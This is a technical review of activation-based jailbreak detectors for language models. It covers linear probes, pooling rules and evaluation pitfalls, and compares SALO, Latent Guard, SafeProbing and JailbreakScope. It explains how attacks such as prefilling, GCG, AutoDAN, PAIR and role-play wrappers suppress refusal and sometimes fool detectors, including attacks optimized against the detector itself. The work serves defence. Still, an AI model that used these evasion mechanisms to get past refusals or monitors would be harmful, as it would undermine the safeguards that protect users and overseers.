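# How activation-based jailbreak detectors perform on attacks that got past a model's refusal

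## What these detectors read, and what counts as an attack that worked

Developers train chat models such as Gemini, Claude and Llama to refuse requests for dangerous help, for example with weapons or computer intrusion. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to get the model to answer such a request anyway. Because refusal training stops only some of these attempts, developers also run detectors alongside the model. A text classifier is a separate model that scores the text of the prompt or answer for harm. An activation-based detector instead reads the numbers that the protected model (the one that answers users) computes while it processes the prompt.

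The model already computes those numbers as it runs, so a detector that reads them needs little extra computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate classifier to screen traffic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation. For a simple detector on activations, it uses 0.1% as an illustrative figure. But this saving is worth little if the detector misses the same prompts that the model fails to refuse. Detectors therefore need to be tested on attacks that have already made a model answer, and many published detection rates do not come from such a test.

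### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update that each layer makes to the vector *h* of token *t* as follows:

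h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + Attn(layer l) + MLP(layer l)

The attention term (Attn) adds information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term adds the result of further computation by a small neural network inside the layer. Each layer therefore adds to the previous layers' output.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can carry information about the whole prompt. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a jailbreak detector for small models, relies on the last token for this reason.

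An activation probe is a small classifier that someone trains on such vectors. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant *b* and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector flags the input. To train the detector, developers run prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" through the protected model, store the activations, and fit *w* and *b* so that the scores match the labels. This training doesn't change the protected model.

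A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a probe of this form on 3,600 prompts and tested it on 400 others from the same collection. Accuracy was 76% in the shallowest layers and 93% in later ones. The 93% measures how well the probe separates familiar kinds of prompts, and accuracy on a new style of attack could be quite different.

### One score from many tokens

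A prompt yields an activation for every token, but the detector must produce a single result, so developers need a pooling rule. Last-token pooling scores only the final activation. Mean pooling averages over all tokens. Running-maximum pooling scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and keeps the highest smoothed score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fourth option, attention pooling, which learns from the training data how much weight to give each token.

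For example, suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the other 980 score 0.05. The mean is 0.067, far below any usual threshold, because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. The maximum of a running average that gives equal weight to the newest token's score and the previous average reaches almost exactly 0.9 by the end of the harmful passage. Last-token pooling could give a high or low score, depending on how much of the passage still shows in the final activation.

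In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested linear probes on very long prompts that contained a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of them. One with a running maximum missed only 1.73%, but false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, got a more extreme result by taking the plain maximum, without smoothing, over probes trained only on last tokens. Across three open models, these probes flagged every jailbreak prompt and every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, so their flags did not distinguish one from the other.

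This is probably partly because weights fitted at one token position do not suit the others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found maximum pooling worse than last-token reading in all six comparisons where the direction came from last tokens, although it did not test directions fitted across all positions. Mean pooling has also performed poorly on shorter inputs. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), last-token reading clearly outperformed mean pooling on LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. A difference in performance between two detectors may therefore be due as much to their pooling rules as to anything about jailbreaks.

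### Why a detector might fail along with refusal, or might not

Models learn to refuse from examples. Developers train them to imitate a mix of ordinary prompts paired with answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe responses on about 95% of toxic prompts. The behaviour takes little data to learn, and it may be shallow. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training on stock refusals with training on other fixed replies that ignore the prompt, and found similar learning curves. It concludes that models acquire refusal as a special case that is easy to learn and overwrite.

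Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models to refuse by three methods and found that the training method changed how the models computed refusal internally. A result from one protected model may therefore not hold for another.

A jailbreak works by changing what the model computes. If that change removes the signal that both the refusal and an activation probe depend on, both fail, and the probe adds nothing on the prompts where it would be most useful. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own probes, which might do relatively worse under direct attack because they are part of the model the attacker is targeting.

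The probe does not have to fail when the refusal does, though. It has its own threshold and its own training examples, which can include jailbreaks, and it can read a different layer or token from the ones that drive the refusal. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the choice of token matters. In their three models, activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few formatting tokens later, at the end of the input, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. A jailbreak could in principle disturb one grouping and leave the other alone, but how often that happens has to be measured.

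### Harmful request, jailbreak attempt, successful jailbreak

Detection studies label their positive examples as harmful requests, jailbreak attempts or successful jailbreaks, and often switch between these labels. A plain request for malware is a harmful request. It becomes a jailbreak attempt if the user wraps it in a role-play or a cipher to get around refusal, and a successful jailbreak only if the model gives an answer that a judge finds harmful. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split an attempt into the exploit (the wrapping) and the payload (the harmful request inside it). They say a blocking detector should stop every successful jailbreak but may block or allow failed ones.

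Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the model as much as on the prompt. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ran 10,800 attempts by 35 methods on five open models. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. The best method worked on more than 90% of requests on one Mistral model, but no method worked on more than 14% on Llama 3.2 3B. A test set built from published jailbreak methods, with no check on which attempts succeeded, therefore probably contains mostly failed attacks.

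Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the judge. Early studies counted every answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was evasive or useless. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. The best, JADES, which breaks the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. On a harder set of 330 answers without open refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that people had labelled about a third of its "successes" as failures. Counting failed attempts as successes also affects detector results, because it moves the measured detection rate on successes towards the rate on failures and makes any real difference between the two look smaller.

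*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers also send the unmodified request to the same model, as many times as the attack was allowed to try. If the model answers it, the attack made no difference, and the case should be counted as a harmful request that met no refusal.

### How researchers score a detector

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises this rate. Harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 at a rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. The rate also depends on which harmless inputs the researchers chose. Doda's last-token probes flagged between 23% and 36% of XSTest, whose prompts are worded to sound alarming, so we shouldn't expect the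 same rate on ordinary traffic.

Many papers avoid picking a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that a deployed system needs. Suppose 5% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the rest score below every attack. The AUROC is then 0.95, but at a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs, the detector catches no attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a variant that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

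Test results also depend on whether the attackers got feedback from the detector being tested. In a static test, researchers use attacks collected beforehand from people or programs that had no such feedback. In an adaptive test, attackers see whether the detector stopped them and try again, so they can search for prompts that get past both the model and the detector. A good static result is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would perform against adaptive attackers.

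### A detection rate that hides the failures

Suppose researchers send 1,000 jailbreak attempts to a model. The model refuses 900 and answers 100 harmfully. The detector flags 855 of the refused attempts and 40 of the answered ones.

| | Attempts | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Model answered | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 895 | 89.5% |

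A paper that reports only the last row would report that the detector catches 89.5% of jailbreaks. Its miss rate on successful jailbreaks, the share of working attacks that it does not flag, is 60%, so the detector lowers the attack success rate only from 10% to 6%. The 89.5% figure is compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 100%, because a detector could reach the same 895 flags by catching 895 refused attempts and none of the answered ones, or 795 refused attempts and all 100 answered ones.

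The 10% in the example is realistic, since it equals the median success rate that Kirch and colleagues found on Qwen 2.5 7B. Gaps between the two groups also occur in practice, though the clearest measurement comes from a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model processes for someone else. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared successful and failed injections separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. On a Qwen model, PIShield, a probe on the last token, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed injections but only 0.637 for successful ones. On a Gemma model, the values were 0.980 and 0.821.

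Some detectors do as well or better on attacks that work. Another activation probe in the same comparison scored 0.873 on successful injections and 0.812 on failed ones in Qwen. For two text detectors in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the injections they missed worked about as often (39% to 44%) as those they caught (37% to 46%). One of Piet and colleagues' systems, which first checks whether the model's response is harmful, caught 95.9% of effective jailbreaks and 81.5% of all attempts. A detector's overall rate doesn't show whether it does better, worse or about the same on attacks that work.

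### Four kinds of test attack

What a detection rate can show about working attacks depends mostly on where the attacks came from.

- *Shown to work on the protected model.* Someone ran the prompt on the same model whose activations the detector reads, and a judge found the answer harmful. Only this check gives the miss rate on successful jailbreaks directly.
- *Shown to work on another model.* Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Claude 3.5 models, according to a classifier of the outputs, while their probes read Claude 3 Sonnet. The attacks were real successes, but an unknown share might have failed on the model that the probes were reading.
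- *Built from known templates without a check.* Doda inserted harmful requests into published jailbreak templates and scored the probes on the result, without recording what the models answered. Kramár and colleagues did much the same for one of their test sets, and for another had an automated rater confirm that the answers were harmful.
- *Made with feedback from the detector.* These are the attacks of an adaptive test. They come closest to a determined opponent, provided that someone also checks the model's answer, since a prompt that slips past the detector and then meets a refusal has done no harm.

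Attacks that a paper calls "adaptive" were not necessarily adapted to the detector. Gupta and Tembey's collection includes adaptive variants, but the attacker revised them only in response to what the model did and never saw a detector score, so they were a static test of the detectors.

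## The view that harm stays readable after refusal fails

The optimistic case for activation-based detectors is that a chat model's activations register a request as harmful before a separate step produces the refusal. On this view, a jailbreak only has to disable the refusal step, so a detector that reads the earlier sign still works on attacks that got past the refusal.

If harm stays readable in a model's activations after refusal fails, a detector should miss few successful jailbreaks, and it should miss them at about the same rate as plain harmful requests. Several experiments support the idea that harm and refusal are separate signals, but fewer measure how many successful jailbreaks a detector catches.

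### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the model's turn. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 58.9%. The rate fell from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B. The requests had not changed, so refusal must depend partly on the formatting tokens that follow them.

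The researchers then built a harm score. At the last token of the user's text, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, which gave a "harmful" center, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. For a new prompt with activation *h*, the score at one layer is

harm score = cos(h, harmful center) − cos(h, harmless center)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive average over all layers means that the prompt lies closer to the harmful center. A refusal score works the same way at the last formatting token, with centers for refused and answered requests. Many harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still had positive harm scores, and harmless requests that it refused had low ones.

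This is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the model's behavior. The difference between the two centers gives a direction, and adding it to a harmless prompt's activations pushes the prompt towards "harmful". Adding the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless prompts, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions cause refusals, this result doesn't distinguish them.

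A further test could distinguish recognizing harm from a tendency to refuse. The researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm should therefore lead to "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favors "No". Adding the harm direction to harmless prompts changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, but the comparison was not perfectly matched. The researchers applied the harm direction only to tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect otherwise.

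Other groups have taken up the distinction. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses the same reversed question to sort attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention term, into those that encode harm and those that carry out refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) varies the role-play around a fixed request and identifies internal states that change refusal and harmful compliance when altered. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It comes from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they warn that it may not hold for larger ones.

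### Attacks that leave the prompt alone

Prefilling is the clearest case for the view. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that it begins by agreeing. Those words come after the prompt, so they can't change the activations that a detector reads at the end of the prompt.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested prefilling on four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On the smallest, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%, and a content check found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text. A linear probe on the last prompt token scored the requests that the model now answered at 0.975 on average, against 0.055 for harmless prompts. The average for answered requests was at least 0.907 on all four models. In a larger test on Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, refusals fell from 100% to 15%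 and the average score was 0.96.

The harm signal can still produce a refusal if it is present early in the answer, but in a prefilling attack the attacker writes that part, which may be why the model answers despite such a strong sign of harm. Kwon added the harm direction to the activations of the answer's tokens during the attack, and refusals returned in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a separate test, adding it to only the first half of the answer restored refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%), while adding it to only the second half restored them in 6%.

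The probe flagged every attacked request and no harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Kwon points out that this result reflects only the probe's ordinary accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt, because the attack does not change the probe's input.

In one of Kwon's experiments, a model given a weaker prefill refused 41 requests and answered 29. Requests with weaker harm scores were more likely to be answered, though the score only partly predicted the outcome (AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72). If this holds for other attacks, successful jailbreaks will tend to be harder to detect, even when the attack itself does nothing to hide the harm. The sample was small, and Kwon did not control for the requests' topic or severity.

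Fine-tuning can also remove refusal without changing the prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

### Latent Guard on requests that the model accepted

Most jailbreaks rewrite the prompt. To test whether the harm signal remains after rewriting, Zhao and colleagues turned their harm score into a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a prompt if its average score is above zero. They built the centers from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta.

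The test used three kinds of jailbreak that had worked on the protected model: suffixes (strings of tokens found by automated search and appended to the request), persuasive rewording, and ready-made templates. It also included harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench collection that the model had accepted without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of each type that the detectors flagged.

| Protected model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Plain request, accepted |
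|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 59.4% |

This test is one of the few that report detection on attacks that had got past the same model's refusal. Its results for suffix attacks support the view that harm stays readable, since Latent Guard missed at most 9% of them. It missed between 25% and 58% of persuasion attacks, and Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive prompts sometimes had negative harm scores, which means the harm signal itself had gone. Results for template attacks varied by model. Latent Guard missed none on the two Llama models and 46.5% on Qwen2.

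However, Zhao and colleagues used a weak test of success. They counted a request as accepted if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list, and no judge checked whether the answer was harmful.

### SALO and the early trace of refusal

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues investigate at which layers and tokens a refusal forms. They then train a detector, SALO, on the activations at those locations.

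The researchers used causal tracing to find activations that could trigger a refusal. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, such as "bomb" and "cake" in an otherwise identical question. They then copied activations at one token, from a few neighboring layers, from the model's run on the harmful prompt into its run on the harmless one. If the model then refused to explain how to bake a cake, the copied activations were enough to trigger a refusal.

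Copying activations before the harmful word had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Copying them at the harmful word caused refusals, even from early layers. The effect was strongest one token later, in the middle layers, then faded along the prompt and partly recovered at the last token. This pattern held on average over 40 prompt pairs. In a separate test on 160 pairs with Llama 3.2 3B, copying activations from three layers caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at the token after the harmful word, using the best layers, but in only about 30% at the final token.

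Hu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks suppress refusal at the end of the prompt but can't erase this earlier trace. The model's structure guarantees part of this for suffix attacks, as it does for prefilling, because text that comes after the request can't change the request's activations. Role-play wrappers place text before the request, which can change those activations, so the claim needs testing for them. The trace is also a sign that a refusal is forming, not the separate harm signal that Zhao and colleagues describe. This difference may not matter much for a detector if the trace survives the attack.

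SALO takes the activations of all prompt tokens from about ten middle layers. Small filters slide over this block and respond to local patterns learned in training. Each filter covers three neighboring layers and two, three or five neighboring tokens. The detector keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these into one score. When it used the average response instead of the maximum, detection of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to 0%.

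SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts after those marked as jailbreaks were removed, so every attack method in the test was held out from training. Its threshold was fixed at the level where it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The attacks were prefilling, GCG (a search for suffixes) and AutoDAN (a search for readable jailbreak prompts).

Hu and colleagues report detection rates over all attempts, including those the model refused. They also report the share of attempts that worked with no detector in place, but don't say how they judged success. If both figures come from the same prompts, they limit how many successful jailbreaks SALO can have missed. On Mistral, for example, 96.8% of AutoDAN attempts worked and SALO missed 1.2% of all attempts. Even if every missed attempt was a successful jailbreak, SALO's miss rate on successful jailbreaks is at most 1.2 / 96.8, or about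 1.2%.

| Attack | Protected model | Attempts that worked | Missed by linear probe, all attempts | Missed by SALO, all attempts | SALO's highest possible miss rate on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Prefilling | Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 31.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Prefilling | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 12.7% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| GCG | Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 41% |
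| GCG | Mistral 7B | 55.4% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| GCG | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 35.8% | 14.6% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral 7B | 96.8% | 68.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |

The limits for prefilling and AutoDAN are low on all three models, which strongly supports the view. The GCG results are much less clear. On Llama, SALO missed more GCG attempts than succeeded, so it could have caught every successful attack or none of them.

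In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues ran GCG on 70 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and read the answers themselves to judge which attacks succeeded. By their percentages, 18 attacks drew harmful content and SALO missed one of them, a miss rate of about 6%. It flagged all 52 failed attempts. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be a good deal higher, but the experiment measures it directly on the protected model. When the researchers also optimized attacks against SALO itself, it flagged 84.3% of them instead of 98.6%, but the attacks that drew harmful content and escaped detection stayed at 1.4% of all attempts.

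The comparison with the linear probe shows that detection depends heavily on the detector's design. On Mistral, the probe must have missed at least two thirds of the successful AutoDAN attacks, while on Qwen it did marginally better than SALO. For GCG on Mistral, the paper's text reports a gain over the probe of up to 75%, but its results table gives 96.5% against 71.0%, a difference of about 25 points. The probe's losses on prefilling are probably due to it reading a token after the attacker's words, since Kwon's argument implies that prefilling can't affect a reading taken at the end of the prompt.

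Hu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. SALO can only work if the harm registers in the protected model's activations, so it may miss requests in an encoding such as Base64 that the model fails to decode. It also gave a low score to a request to review a product the writer had never used, which is dishonest but which the model had little tendency to refuse. Causal tracing shows that certain activations are enough to cause a refusal, but not that they are necessary. The best layers to use in models above 70 billion parameters are unknown.

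### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

A jailbreak that hides the harm in the prompt may still produce a plainly harmful answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in both the prompt and the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts they describe as successful jailbreaks. With DAN, which gives the model a persona, the prompt's activations still pointed towards harm but no longer towards refusal, as the view predicts. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, removed the sign of harm and left the sign of refusal, yet the model answered. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, removed both signs.

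The signal of harm returned once the model was writing its answer. Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts lay close to ordinary harmful answers. CodeAttack answers gave a weaker signal, but it was still distinct from that of harmless answers. Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which a working detector would not know in advance. They also compared the positions of groups of prompts and did not report how many individual attacks a detector would flag.

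In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (January 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues do report the results of acting on such a signal. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses at a random 20% of the answer's tokens, temporarily adds the words "Note that this is", and measures the probability that a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". If that probability is high enough, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a refusal. Because it uses the model's word probabilities rather than its activations, it is only indirect evidence about activation probes. Over three attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B, SafeProbing left 93.1% of responses safe with the fine-tuning and 90.3% without it, so the effect did not depend mainly on the fine-tuning.

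The full test applied seven attack methods to the 520 requests in AdvBench and used Llama Guard 3 to judge success. SafeProbing reduced the average share of attempts that produced a harmful answer from 69.0% with no defense to 4.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral 7B. Assuming each model would have written the same answers in both runs, SafeProbing missed about 7% of successful jailbreaks on Qwen and about 2% on Mistral.

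Results were weaker for DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. In a smaller test on other models, the same calculation gives miss rates of about 27% on Llama 3.1 8B, 34% on Qwen3 8B and 48% on GLM-4 9B.

The timing of the checks made a large difference. For an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen, 26.7% of responses were safe with no defense, 28.8% with a single check at the end, and 93.1% with checks at 5% of tokens. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where 86.9% were safe with one final check and 98.8% with checks at 5% of tokens. A sample answer about identity theft may explain the difference. The model readily accepted the words "illegal and unethical" after the harmful steps, but not after the closing paragraph about protecting organizations.

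Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not compare these checks with reading the prompt alone, so their results don't show how much reading the answer improves detection. The PAIR results of Chua and colleagues suggest that it could help a lot against attacks that disguise the request. Reading the answer also slows responses, which took 12% longer with checks at 5% of tokens and 48% longer at 20%. A detector that waits for harmful text may act after the user has seen some of it, unless the service holds the answer back.

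### Whether the signal is strong enough to act on

One objection is that a signal can be clear on average but too weak at any usable threshold. In their own comparisons, Hu and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures how far the last token's activation points along a fixed refusal direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.90 on XSTest. But at the threshold that flags 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts, it caught only 13.3% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench and 0.4% of GCG attacks. Since it missed most plain requests too, the attack explains only part of its failure on GCG.

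SALO caught 98.3% of the same plain requests at the same false-positive rate, so the activations contained a usable signal that the simple detector missed. To that extent, the objection applies to particular detectors rather than to the view itself.

Kwon's probe was less reliable when the wording of the requests changed. It gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but the harmful prompts in XSTest averaged only 0.49, just below its threshold of 0.5. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training on a wider mix of harmful requests raised detection, but it also raised that false-positive rate to 64%.

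Latent Guard had similar trouble on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. On Qwen2, it flagged 34% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. On Llama 2, it flagged 73% and 65%, little better than flagging prompts at random. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small, narrow set of examples used to compute the two centers. On another dataset, adding about 50 harmful examples from the category under test raised detection of sexual content on Qwen2 from 21.5% to 94.1%. They give no false-positive rate for the version with added examples, so the gain may have come partly from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

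Even SALO's results depend on a threshold with a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest, and the same rate on ordinary traffic would flag many harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues expect the rate on ordinary traffic to be negligible because most XSTest prompts are unusually hard to classify. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and they acknowledge that results at one threshold can't replace testing a range of thresholds on a service's real traffic.

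## The view that a successful jailbreak also misleads the detector

Refusal and an activation probe both depend on the protected model's activations. According to the pessimistic view, a jailbreak works by making a harmful request look harmless in those activations. The model then answers, and the probe also scores the request as harmless.

An attacker who tries many rewordings of a request could make this worse. Suppose the attacker tries 100, and the strength of the harm signal varies among them. If the model refuses whenever the signal is strong, it will answer only the rewordings with the weakest signal, which are also the ones a probe is most likely to miss. The attacker doesn't need to know that a detector exists. Kwon's small experiment, in which the model more often answered requests with weaker harm scores, fits this pattern.

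### Successful attacks look more like harmless requests

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in the activations that controls refusal, then tested how one adversarial suffix affected it in Qwen 1.8B Chat. On 128 harmful requests, the last token's activation pointed strongly along this direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length made little difference. Adding the adversarial suffix made the activation closely resemble that of a harmless request. This result covers only one suffix on one small model, and the refusal direction may differ from the one for harm.

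Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared successful and failed attempts by three attack methods on four models. In every comparison except PAIR on Gemma 7B (11 of 12), the successful attempts lay closer on average to harmless prompts than the failed ones did.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) computed a harm direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions and compared it with the activations of successful jailbreaks. In most of the four models they tested, effective jailbreaks reduced the harm signal. However, the size of the reduction had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked, which suggests that hiding harm is not the main cause of success.

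*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also had mixed results. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. When a model still refused an adversarial prompt, its refusal features hardly changed. The harm features behaved differently in the two models tested.

### How JailbreakScope measures the shift

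*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gives this view its most detailed support. The researchers tested seven jailbreak methods on five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna 1.5 families. They used an automated judge to identify successful attacks and checked by hand that the answers gave concrete, usable help. The models are old, and what appears to be an earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens*, came out in 2024.

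The researchers took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 turn each into a similar harmless one. They trained probes on the last token's activation at each layer, using 70% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, accuracy in Llama 2 7B approached 99% from about layer 10. They then ran the probes on jailbreak prompts and used the probes' probability of "safe" to measure how far an attack had shifted the prompt towards harmless ones.

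Most jailbreaks looked safe in the first ten or so layers, where the probes were less accurate. The methods differed more in the last ten layers. In Llama 2 7B, three methods still looked safe there: ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as completing a table; CodeChameleon, which encrypts it; and DeepInception, which nests it in layers of fiction. AutoDAN and PAIR looked harmful by the final layers.

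The probes were trained only on short, plain requests, so a "safe" score might reflect unfamiliar formatting. A second check, which translated each layer's activation into the most likely opening words of an answer, makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. For DeepInception and ReNeLLM, these words included "Here" and "Sure" but no refusal words. For some PAIR prompts, refusal words stayed likely up to the last layer. The check shows whether the model was about to refuse, but not whether it represented the request as harmful.

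He and colleagues don't say whether they removed failed attempts before running the probes. If they didn't, the AutoDAN results on Llama 2 7B come mostly from failed attempts, because only 23% of its attempts worked. They do report that some successful attacks stayed close to ordinary harmful prompts.

### The link between the probe and the refusal circuit

The researchers also looked for circuits, small groups of components that push the model towards refusing or agreeing. They calculated how much each attention head's output raised the score of a refusal word such as "Sorry" relative to an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

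They scaled the refusal head's activity to 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head's activity to 1 on harmless prompts. Leaving out a constant, the circuit shift for a prompt is then

circuit shift = activity of agreement head − activity of refusal head

Across the five models, the correlation between this shift and the probe's "safe" probability ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, so in a linear fit, one would account for about 41% to 62% of the variation in the other. This supports the claim that a probe tends to fail when refusal does. However, the two measures are not independent, because the researchers used the probe's own direction to choose the words that define the heads' scores. This probably inflated the correlation.

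The correlation also doesn't show that larger shifts make attacks succeed. The table compares success rates from the paper with circuit shifts calculated from the paper's average head activities.

| Prompt type | Llama 2 7B: success rate | Llama 2 7B: circuit shift | Vicuna 1.5 7B: success rate | Vicuna 1.5 7B: circuit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0% | −1.02 | 3% | −0.84 |
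| ReNeLLM | 41% | 0.62 | 44% | −0.25 |
| CodeChameleon | 37% | 0.52 | 68% | −0.50 |
| DeepInception | 36% | 0.90 | 49% | 0.24 |
| PAIR | 30% | −0.02 | 52% | −0.17 |
| GPTFuzz | 26% | −0.21 | 58% | −0.53 |
| GCG | 24% | −0.02 | 66% | −0.39 |
| AutoDAN | 23% | −0.74 | 56% | −0.18 |
| Harmless request | n/a | 1.08 | n/a | 0.57 |

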